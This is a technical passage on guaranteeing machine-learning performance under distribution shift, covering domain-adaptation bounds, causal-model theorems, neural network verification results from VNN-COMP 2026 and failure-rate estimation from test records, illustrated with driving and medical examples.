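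Training therefore uses the same data in both worlds and produces the same network. If that network is wrong about a share e of the flashing white lights in world A, it is wrong about a share 1 − e of them in world B, so its error rate on these lights is at least 50% in at least one of the two worlds. Neither a better training method nor a larger test on the old scenarios can help, because the data doesn't depend on which world the car is in.

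*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that has labelled cases from the old environment and unlabelled pictures of the new one. It considers covariate shift, where the same input has the same correct answer in both environments. The paper proves that this assumption doesn't guarantee low error in the new environment, even when combined with one of two others: that the inputs look alike in the two environments, or that some simple rule does well in both. With either combination, for any learner and any amount of data, there is a world in which the learner has at least an even chance of being wrong about half or more of the new cases.

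One of the proofs places the inputs on a line, with the old cases at the odd-numbered points and the new cases at the even-numbered points between them. The answer for every old case is "no". The answer for every new case is "no" in one world and "yes" in the other. No input occurs in both environments, so covariate shift holds in both worlds and the learner cannot use it to tell them apart. Camera frames pose the same problem because two frames are almost never identical. Engineers need the stronger assumption that *similar* frames have the same answer, and they have to define "similar".

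The same problem affects reweighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new environment. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. The learner can only choose a cut-off, with "yes" below it and "no" above. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong on the 10% of cases above 0.9. Now suppose the new environment contains only inputs above 0.9. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the answer for these inputs is still "yes", but raises it from 0% to 100% if the answer has changed to "no", and the learner sees the same data in both cases.

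### As good as the evidence allows

A weaker guarantee is possible without any assumption about the new environment. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) consider hospitals with plenty of data that want to build a diagnostic tool for rural clinics with almost none. They start with a family of possible rules and discard every rule whose error exceeds a set limit at any hospital. The hospitals' data give no reason to prefer one remaining rule to another at a new clinic, so the guarantee is that the tool will do about as well there as the worst remaining rule.

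If the hospitals differ in useful ways, their data rule out the bad decision rules and Dwork and colleagues' guarantee is strong. But the data can't rule out a shortcut that works at every one of these hospitals, such as looking for the surgeon's tools. The guarantee then allows the model to do as badly at a new hospital as that shortcut would, so it can become meaningless without any sign of this in the data.

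They also calculate how much data this takes. The number of labelled cases needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of hospitals if a rule has to pass at every one, but does not depend on the number of hospitals if a rule may fail at 1% of them. With 1,000 hospitals, allowing these failures cuts the data needed about tenfold, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but more rules remain, so the guarantee is weaker.

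In the worst case, labelled cases from the clinic reduce the need for hospital data only once there are nearly enough of them to train the tool on the clinic's data alone.

To get an absolute limit on the error, engineers have to assume something about how the environments are related. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different setting, where such an assumption is needed even if the learner is allowed some errors. The four bounds below use different assumptions.

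### Adding the distance between environments

The most direct assumption is that the new distribution Q is close to the old distribution P. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. "The network f is wrong" is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than this distance:

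error of f under Q ≤ error of f under P + TV(P, Q).

When the pedestrian detector described earlier moved to the delivery vans, the share of night frames rose from 5% to 50%, and the detector's error rose from 3.4% to 16%. If nothing else changed, the distance is 0.45, and the bound is 3.4% + 45% = 48.4%. The bound is much higher than the actual error because it allows for the detector getting all the additional night frames wrong.

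For a system that may make only one dangerous error in a million decisions, the bound can guarantee that rate only if the distance between the old and new environments is below one in a million, even when the error in the old environment is almost zero. If heavy rain appears in 1.1% of a car's frames instead of 1%, the distance is already at least 0.001, or a thousand times that limit.

Engineers can't confirm from data that the distance is this small. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a version of this bound with separate terms for changes in the inputs and in the correct answers. They point out that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample without knowing more about the distributions. Engineers can show that two environments are far apart by finding one event, such as rain, whose frequency has changed,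 but they can't show that the environments are close, because some event they haven't examined may have changed more.

### Counting only the differences that matter to the network

Total variation includes every possible difference between the environments, even those that no network of the chosen design could respond to. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replace it with a narrower measure. Let H be the family of rules that training can choose from, such as all networks of one design. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the cases, and that share may differ between environments. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of rules in H. The bound is

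error of f under Q ≤ error of f under P + ½·d + λ,

where λ is the smallest total that any single rule in H can achieve when its errors in the two environments are added together.

For example, suppose that f has an error of 2% in the old environment and that d is 0.30. Suppose also that the best joint rule, h*, has an error of 0.4% in the old environment and 0.6% in the new one, so that λ is 0.01. The bound is

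0.02 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.18.

The proof takes three steps. In the old environment, f and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 2.4% of cases. In the new environment, their disagreement can rise by at most 15 percentage points, to 17.4%. There, f can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong too, so its error is at most 17.4% + 0.6% = 18%.

The bound becomes useless when the environments are fully distinguishable. If one pair of rules in H always disagrees in the new environment and never in the old one, ½·d is 1, so the bound is at least 100%, which every network satisfies. Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so if H contains that network and a rule that always gives the same answer, ½·d is almost 1. Yet a pneumonia network trained at one of these hospitals did only moderately worse at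 the other, which this bound could not have guaranteed.

The three terms also differ in how well engineers can check them. Engineers can measure the old error with a held-out test, and they can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell the environments apart. But finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, and a poor one makes the environments look more alike than they are, so a certificate that relies on it can set the error bound too low.

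The theorem also adds a term for sampling error:

4 · √[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

Here, m is the number of unlabelled images from each environment, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that rules in H can label in every possible way. If v = 1,000 (small for a neural network), m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 2, so the bound again exceeds 100%. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 260 million images from each environment.

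The last term, λ, is the hardest to check. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring it usually requires at least some labelled data from the new environment. Engineers who have enough such data don't need the bound, because they can test f on the data directly.

Many training methods try to reduce the divergence by learning features that look the same in both environments. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that this doesn't guarantee a small error in the new environment, even if the error in the old one is small. Suppose the brighter half of the images at one hospital show diseased tissue, while at another hospital the darker half do. If the feature is an image's brightness rank within its own hospital, it has the same distribution at both, so the divergence is zero. But a classifier that uses this feature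 to label every image correctly at the first hospital is wrong about every image at the second, and λ is 1.

### When no case becomes much more common

The third bound multiplies the old error instead of adding to it. Suppose that no case is more than B times as likely in the new environment as in the old one, so that Q(x, y) ≤ B·P(x, y) for every input x and answer y. The cases that f gets wrong then become at most B times as likely in total:

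error of f under Q ≤ B · error of f under P.

With an old error of 0.0001 and B = 50, the new error is at most 0.005. The additive bound could be useless here, because the total variation distance between two such environments can be as large as 0.98. For the pedestrian detector in the vans, night frames become ten times as common, so B is 10 and the bound is 34%. That is about twice the actual error of 16%, but tighter than the additive bound of 48.4%.

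Multiplying the old error by B works well for networks that are already very accurate. But with B = 50, guaranteeing an error of at most one in a million in the new environment requires an error of at most one in 50 million in the old one, and a team would need an enormous test to demonstrate that.

The assumption fails if the new environment contains anything that was impossible in the old one. For example, no finite B covers a snowy road if the old data could never include snow. B also depends on the single case whose frequency rises most, and that case may be too rare to appear in a sample. Engineers would have to argue for a value of B from what they know about the system's use, such as that no customer does more than half their driving at night. They would also have to assume that new night frames will be like the old ones.

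Knowing B may not be enough for a more precise guarantee. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a question-answering system that may decline to answer. Its operator wants a certificate that it will answer at least a share β of the new questions, and that at most a share α of those answers will be wrong. The certifier has labelled questions from the old environment and unlabelled ones from the new, and must refuse to certify if the evidence is insufficient. Liu and colleagues prove that, however large the sample, a certifier who knows only B cannot do as well as one who knows exactly how much more common each question has become.

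One way around this is to divide the questions into groups before looking at the data, and to assume that all questions within a group become more or less common by the same factor. In 1,024 simulated settings, this method never gave a false guarantee, but it issued a certificate in only eight. A version that used the exact factors issued one in 583, again with no false guarantees. A simple method that used estimates without allowing for their errors gave false guarantees significantly often in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tried their method on a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it issued no certificate. Such caution is right for a safety-critical system, but it leaves the operator without a guarantee.

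Finding a good rule for the new environment can be even harder than bounding the error of an existing one. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the environments are related, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some of the settings they study, most of these cases can be unlabelled and drawn from the new environment, which often makes them much cheaper to collect.

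### A guarantee for every distribution in a ball

A distributionally robust certificate covers a set of possible environments. The simplest set contains every mix of the tested groups, and worst-group accuracy already covers it. A larger set is a ball, which contains every distribution within a radius r of the training distribution. The radius is usually measured in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

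If the loss changes by at most L for every unit that a case moves, then for every distribution Q in the ball,

average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + L·r.

With an old loss of 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.07. Unlike the ratio bound, it can cover cases that were impossible in the old environment, as long as they are close to old cases. But it needs a measure of distance that fits the task. A pixel-based distance puts a street at night very far from the same street by day, even with the same people in it.

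The old data don't determine the radius r, so someone, usually the team that builds the system, has to choose it by judging how different the future might be. If r is too small, the real environment lies outside the ball and the certificate doesn't apply, but if r is too large, the certified loss may be too high to be useful. A regulator should therefore treat the choice of r as part of the safety claim and ask for evidence to support it.

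Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, show how the radius affects performance in the environment that a system actually meets. Earlier theory had mostly dealt with the old environment or with the worst case in the ball. Their bound is for a decision chosen to minimise the worst loss in the ball. Apart from sampling error, it limits the loss in the new environment to the sum of three parts:

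- the lowest loss that any decision can achieve in the old environment
- L times the distance from the new environment to the nearest point of the ball
- a penalty for caution, which is how much the loss of the best old decision can rise within the ball

For example, suppose the lowest old loss is 0.05, L is 1, and the new environment is at a distance of 0.3. Suppose also that the best old decision is less sensitive than most, so the penalty is only 0.4·r. The table shows the bound for four choices of r.

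| Radius r | Distance not covered | Penalty | Bound on the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The best radius equals the distance to the new environment, which the team doesn't know in advance. Li and colleagues accept that learning is generally impossible without information about the shift, and assume that the team knows either its size or its direction. They compare the radius method with robust satisficing, in which the team sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius and makes the loss rise as slowly as possible as the environment moves away. The radius method is better if the team knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can be better if the team knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

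The sampling error in these bounds shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, while some earlier bounds need far more data as the number of input dimensions grows. But the theory requires bounded inputs and a loss that never jumps. An error count can jump, because a tiny change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a team would have to bound a smoother loss instead. Li and colleagues tested the methods on stock-keeping problems, not neural networks, for which L can be very large.

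Future conditions are hard to predict even when the possible ones are familiar. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies markets that switch between regimes, and notes that a valid certificate has to cover the least favourable mix of regimes that might come. On artificial data, the paper's penalty for uncertainty about the future mix correlated at 0.716 with the actual gap in performance. On real data the correlation was only 0.084. The method separated the real regimes almost perfectly, but it was hard to predict which would come next.

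### Why the distance has to include the answers

For a classifier, the distance in these bounds has to cover changes in the correct answers as well as in the images. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) propose a bound that would not need to measure changes in the answers. They assume covariate shift, measure the distance between the images alone, and multiply it by the sensitivity of the network's loss. Tools for proving statements about single inputs can limit that sensitivity. Every part of the bound could then be computed without labelled data from the new environment.

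However, the proof contains a mistake. When Gokavarapu and colleagues compare the loss on two images, they use the first image's correct answer for both. A counterexample is a detector that always outputs "no pedestrian", trained where 1% of frames show a pedestrian. Its output never changes, so its sensitivity is zero, and the proposed bound stays at 1% however much the environment changes. In an environment where every frame shows a pedestrian, the detector's error is 100%. The covariate shift assumption still holds, because each frame has the same correct answer in both environments.

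The argument would work if every case kept its correct answer as it moved. Unlabelled images can't show whether this is true.

### What it takes to adapt to many shifts

The four bounds depend on how much the environment has changed, but not on what caused the change, which can matter more. In an invented example, 30% of patients have low blood pressure, and 90% of them take a certain drug, as do 10% of the other patients. About 79% of the patients who take the drug have low blood pressure. This could be because the drug lowers blood pressure, or because doctors give it to patients whose blood pressure is already low and it has no effect on their blood pressure.

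If a new ward gives the drug to everyone, 79% of its patients will have low blood pressure in the first world, but only 30% in the second. A system that raises an alarm when the probability of low blood pressure exceeds 50% should therefore do so for every patient in the first world and for none in the second. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the impossibility argument applies again. The worlds differ in their causal models, which describe which variables affect which others, and how strongly. Invariant risk minimisation also relies on causal relations staying the same across environments.

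*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model, in the sense that anyone who knows the agent's goal and its decisions under all these shifts could reconstruct the model from them. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are the best possible, and if they fall slightly short, its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

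The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a car should slow down if the probability of ice exceeds 20%, and ice forms only below freezing. The car can't observe the road surface, but it is given the probability q that the temperature is below freezing. An ideal controller starts to slow down when q times the probability of ice in freezing weather reaches 20%. If it does so at q = 25%, the probability of ice in freezing weather must be 80%. Richens and Everitt repeat this with other variables and other mixtures of changes to recover the whole model, including variables that the agent never observes.

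The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a fixed way that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a certain value.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Adapting without this knowledge is harder, so the result also applies to agents that can do that.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine how good the outcome is. This fits a diagnosis, but not steering a car, where each action changes the next situation. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such tasks.
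- The best decision depends on the environment, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The task isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable affects the outcome but never its average. This is why the theorem covers "almost all" tasks.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system with the same ability would need equivalent knowledge.

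A manufacturer can't use the theorem to certify a network, because the theorem assumes an agent that already does well under all those shifts, which is what the certificate would have to prove. Reconstructing the causal model also requires knowing the agent's decisions under all of them. A network that has passed tests under only a few shifts may have learned only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under such shifts. But this doesn't show that a given network has such a model or uses it.

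The theorem is more useful for showing when the training data cannot support a guarantee. If the data fit two causal models that require different decisions, as in the blood-pressure example, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts using those data alone. The hospital would need a further assumption or a different kind of data, such as results from a trial that gives the drug to randomly chosen patients.

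## Proving that a decision survives a stated change

A trained network is a fixed formula, so engineers can sometimes prove how it will behave on a given input under every version of a stated change, instead of testing a few versions. Computer scientists call this network verification. Unlike bounds over whole distributions, it needs no assumption about how often each condition will occur.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, writes the property to prove as an implication from a condition on the input to a condition on the output. For an image x with the correct answer y, and a set S(x) of changed versions that all keep that answer, the property is

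if x′ is in S(x), then f(x′) = y.

This property, correctness preservation for one input x, holds if the network is correct on every changed version of x in the set S(x). S(x) usually contains far too many versions to try one by one, so a program called a verifier tries to prove the property instead. The verifier can succeed, find a counterexample (a changed version that the network gets wrong) or run out of time.

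### Pushing bounds through the layers

Most verifiers calculate limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input t, between −1 and 1, and two units that compute max(0, t) and max(0, −t). Its score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two units, and a positive score means "obstacle". Only one unit can be above zero at a time, so the score never falls below 0.5.

With interval bounds, the verifier records only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds allow a sum as high as 2 and a score as low as −0.5. They don't include the fact that the two units can't both be 1, so the proof fails even though the decision never changes.

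Linear bounds keep that connection by using a straight line in t as an upper limit for each unit. For this range of inputs, max(0, t) is never above (t + 1)/2, and max(0, −t) is never above (1 − t)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, t cancels out and leaves 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, which proves the property.

In larger networks, even linear bounds are often too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the earlier example, if it treats negative and positive t separately, one unit is exactly zero in each case, and plain intervals are enough. But every unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about a million billion cases. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every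 case. Tools therefore either accept approximate bounds or use more computing time.

### The maximum safe radius

Most work on verification takes S(x) to be a ball, the set of all inputs within some distance r of x. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. *Quantifying safety risks of deep neural networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2023) measures a network's safety at an input by the maximum safe radius, the radius of the largest ball that contains no safety risk. The paper defines a risk as a mismatch between the network's decision and human perception, which includes both wrong answers and inputs that people find easy but the network is unsure about.

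*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) defines the radius as the distance to the nearest input that causes an error. Xu and colleagues calculate it from how fast the network's output can change. If the correct answer leads by a margin m, and that margin can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then no input closer than m/L can change the decision.

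Suppose a detector takes two pixels as input, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂, which is 0.6 here, and a positive score means "obstacle". If each pixel can change by up to r, the score can fall by at most 2r + 3r = 5r. The score therefore stays positive for any r below 0.6/5 = 0.12, which is the maximum safe radius.

For real networks, verifiers usually have only an upper bound on L. According to *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), most sound verifiers can calculate only a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Engineers can rely on this lower bound, but it may make a network look more fragile than it is.

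### Why a ball is the wrong set for a scenario

Now suppose that the light changes and adds the same amount b to both pixels, where b is anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The detector's score becomes

2(0.6 + b) − 3(0.2 + b) = 0.6 − b.

This is at least 0.3 over the whole range, which proves that the detector keeps reporting an obstacle.

A verifier that bounds each pixel separately can't prove this. It allows x₁ to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the lowest score is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. That score requires x₁ to get darker while x₂ gets brighter, which a shared change in brightness cannot cause.

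A ball has the same weakness. The safe ball of radius 0.12 is too small to include a brightness change of 0.3, and a ball of radius 0.3 includes combinations of pixel changes that do change the decision. The problem is worse for real pictures, because a ball of radius 0.5 around any picture includes one that is uniformly mid-grey. No network can be correct throughout both the ball around a picture of a pedestrian and the ball around a picture of an empty road, because both contain the same grey picture.

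Engineers can instead describe the change with a formula T that has a parameter b, and attach the formula to the front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then has to check a range of values for b rather than a range for each of thousands of pixels.

The same detector shows how this works for fog. A crude formula mixes each pixel with light grey, at 0.8, in a proportion a. The score is then

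(1 − a) × 0.6 + a × (2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.8) = 0.6 − 1.4a,

which stays positive until a reaches about 0.43. In real fog, distant objects fade more than near ones, so a better formula needs the distance to the object behind each pixel, and an ordinary photograph doesn't record that.

Rotation also has a formula, with the angle as its parameter. But rotating a digital image requires blending neighbouring pixels, so the pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. A verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals and bound each one separately.

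Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, point out that methods based on explicit formulas cover only a small set of hand-designed changes.

### Changes learned from examples

Robey gives the example of snow on a street sign, which would be hard to describe with a simple formula. A chapter of the thesis, written with Haoze Wu and others, instead uses a generative model G to produce the change. G takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and returns an altered picture. Changing z can change the amount of fog, for instance. In the experiments, G learned to vary the scale, brightness, contrast and blur of handwritten digits, and the brightness and fog in small colour photographs.

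Engineers then join the generator to the classifier and verify the two as a single network. The property is

if the size of z is at most δ, then f(G(x, z)) = y.

Generators often end in smooth S-shaped functions, but many verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. The method in the thesis therefore bounds each curve between straight lines, and tightens the bounds where they are too loose to complete a proof.

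A successful proof covers every picture that the generator can produce within the limit δ. To apply the proof to real fog, engineers also have to assume that the generator reproduces real fog. The theory that Robey relies on gives conditions under which, with high probability, a real altered picture is within some small distance β of one that the generator can produce from a z of limited size. But unless β is zero, the real picture may lie just outside the verified set, so engineers would also have to prove that the decision holds within β of every generated picture.

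Robey acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but notes that a failed proof can be useful. It comes with a counterexample, which people can inspect to see whether the classifier got a plausible image wrong or the generator produced an implausible one. A successful proof provides no image to inspect, and a generator that barely alters its input would make the property easy to prove. Engineers therefore need to check separately that the generator's range of fog is realistic.

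Yang and colleagues use words to specify a change to a picture, with models such as CLIP. These models turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and choose the caption whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's. The embeddings of two captions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second caption's embedding and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the decision rule is simple at this stage, they can calculate exactly where the answer changes. For one picture of a gyoza dumpling, the answer stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the rotation and then became "samosa".

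This method needs no training pictures for each new change, but the proof applies to the altered embeddings, not to photographs. Experiments are needed to test whether a photograph of a triangular gyoza would produce an embedding on the calculated path. Yang and colleagues found good agreement in such experiments on generated and real pictures, but these tests can't prove that the result holds for photographs.

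### Random changes, and what their probability means

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for networks that are too large or complicated for the methods above. Engineers replace the network f with a classifier g, which alters many copies of a picture by random amounts, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Yang and colleagues list TSS as a method that applies random transformations to the picture instead of adding random noise to each pixel.

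For brightness, the random amounts can come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the answer "obstacle" with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g keeps that answer for every additional brightness change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the earlier comparison of accuracies. An additional change b shifts the whole distribution of random amounts by b. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of "obstacle" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ), which stays above one half as long as b is below the limit.

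Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling. For example, suppose σ is 0.2 and f outputs "obstacle" for all of 1,000 random versions. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate covers brightness changes of up to about 0.49.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unusually favourable sample produced a false certificate. It is not the share of brightness levels at which the classifier fails, nor the chance that the picture contains no obstacle. If a team certifies 10,000 pictures this way, up to about ten certificates may be false on average.

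The guarantee also applies to g, not to the original network f. A car would have to run f many times on every camera frame, and a limited number of runs may not give g's true answer. For rotation, the proof also has to allow for blending between pixels, which makes two successive rotations of a digital picture give a slightly different result from one larger rotation.

### How much current tools can prove

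The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools run on rented cloud computers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on six groups of image problems.

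| Task | Parameters | Change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 to 0.9 million | Slant, learned by a generator | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Small changes to pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
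| Photographs, small transformers | About 0.07 million | Up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 properties undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than simple units.

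The digit problems come from the same line of work as Robey's chapter, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than a second on each. This is good evidence that verification can handle a learned change when the network is small. The camera movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The camera problems also give each pixel its own lowest and highest value over the movement, which loses the connection between pixels, as in the brightness example.

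None of these groups is a random sample of ordinary pictures. For the 200-class photographs and the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the problems and left out pictures that were too easy to verify. A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of all test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that the answer survives the change. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks that developers had trained to be easy to verify, each tested on 10,000 pictures. On small photographs in ten classes, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the highest certified accuracy was 35.5%, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. Across all six networks, 5% of the properties were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

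Engineers also have to trust the verifier, which can contain bugs. In the main track, the organisers rejected at least one result from eight of the 13 tools. Most of these rejections came from one unfinished tool that returned invalid counterexamples, but even the winner had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

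Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, which can change a decision very close to the boundary. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

### A controller and a drone in one proof

A proof about a single decision isn't enough for a controller, because each action changes the next input and small errors can add up. One group of problems in the competition therefore combines a network that flies a four-rotor drone with a model of how the drone moves.

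The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which acts as a measure of how far the drone is from stable flight. The main condition is that, for every state x in a stated region,

V(next state) < V(x).

If this holds wherever V is below some limit c, a drone that starts in that region can't leave it, because V would have to rise first. Proving the condition for a single step therefore shows that the drone stays in the region for the whole flight.

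The competition divides the task into 80 randomly chosen rings, each containing the states for which V lies between two values. The winning tool proved stability for 68 rings, in about 13 seconds each, and found counterexamples in the other 12. The 68 proofs therefore don't show that the drone is stable throughout the region.

These proofs cover all the states in a ring, not just those close to recorded flights. However, the model of the drone's movement is itself a small network trained to imitate the physics, so engineers have to assume it is accurate, as they do with a fog generator. The controller also receives the drone's state as six numbers rather than estimating it from a camera image.

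Another group of problems includes a simulated camera. A generator produces pictures of a taxiway from an aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment, and a network steers the aircraft from these pictures. Each property requires the steering to stay close to that of a simple linear rule over a small range of positions and conditions. The winning tool proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the other. Engineers can then use the linear rule in a separate analysis of where the aircraft will go.

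### From tested pictures to new ones

When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can verify its behaviour over whole regions of input values. A long-standing example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five inputs that describe the situation of the aircraft. In a verification competition, the winning tool proved 139 of 186 properties of these networks and refuted the other 47.

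A camera frame has thousands of inputs, and most combinations of pixel values don't show anything recognisable. Engineers therefore verify small sets of images close to particular test pictures. A proof that the network recognises one pedestrian in any light between dusk and noon doesn't guarantee that it will recognise a different pedestrian, even at noon.

Like an ordinary held-out score, certified accuracy estimates the share of new pictures from the same distribution for which the verified property holds. It can also limit the error in a new environment if every picture there is a changed version of one from the old distribution, and the change is in the verified set and leaves the correct answer the same. For the network with a certified accuracy of 66.0%, the error in such an environment would be at most 34%, apart from sampling error. This limit might apply to the same streets after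 a small, known change to the camera, but not to a new city, because pictures of its streets aren't altered versions of the old ones.

### A formula for "same scene, different conditions"

Even for a single picture, verification requires an exact description of what can change. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses the example of a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the runway's centre line, up to 10 metres either way, and how far it has turned, up to 15 degrees. The lighting, the time of day and the choice of runway should not affect these estimates.

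Correctness preservation requires the output to change by three metres if the aircraft moves three metres to the left, and to stay the same if the sun goes down.

The sunset property is simple to state, but to verify it, engineers need a formula or a generator that turns a picture taken at noon into the picture the same camera would take at dusk. Valentin notes that the sun's angle affects shadows and reflections differently depending on the runway surface, so changing the overall brightness isn't enough. The network also has to cope with unfamiliar objects and other disturbances that engineers can't define in advance, and for these they have neither a formula nor examples to train a generator on.

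## Estimating failure rates when the mix of scenarios changes

Engineers can estimate a system's failure rate by testing it in conditions such as dusk and dust and counting its failures. They don't have to model the change in conditions or look inside the network. But they need a great many trials, and each scenario has to come up about as often in those trials as it will in use.

### What a record without failures shows

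Let p be the probability that a system fails on a randomly drawn trial. It then passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a record without failures would be a surprise, so engineers rule out every value of p that gives such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which for large n is about 3/n. If a system passes 30,000 trials without failing, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.0001. With one failure, the bound would be about 4.7/n instead.

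The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a train's obstacle detector fails dangerously at most once in ten million hours, engineers would have to run it for 30 million hours without a failure, which is about 3,400 years for a single train.

The trials also have to be independent, and successive camera frames are not. Suppose that 300 night frames come from three drives, and that all the frames from one drive succeed or fail together. Then there are only three independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 63% instead of 1%.

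### A clean record that is mostly daylight

Suppose a braking system passes 30,000 independent trials without a failure, 29,700 of them by day and 300 at night. The pooled bound is 3/30,000, or 0.0001. This is correct for customers who do 1% of their driving at night, but the delivery company described earlier does half of its driving at night.

To get a bound for the company's vans, engineers can bound day and night separately. If each bound had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 10%. They therefore allow each only 2.5%, which changes the rule from 3/n to about 3.7/n:

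day: 3.7/29,700 ≈ 0.00012

night: 3.7/300 ≈ 0.0123

even mix: 0.5 × 0.00012 + 0.5 × 0.0123 ≈ 0.006.

The bound for the vans is about sixty times the pooled bound, although the system and its test record are the same. Nearly all of the vans' bound comes from the night trials. The system may never fail at night, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

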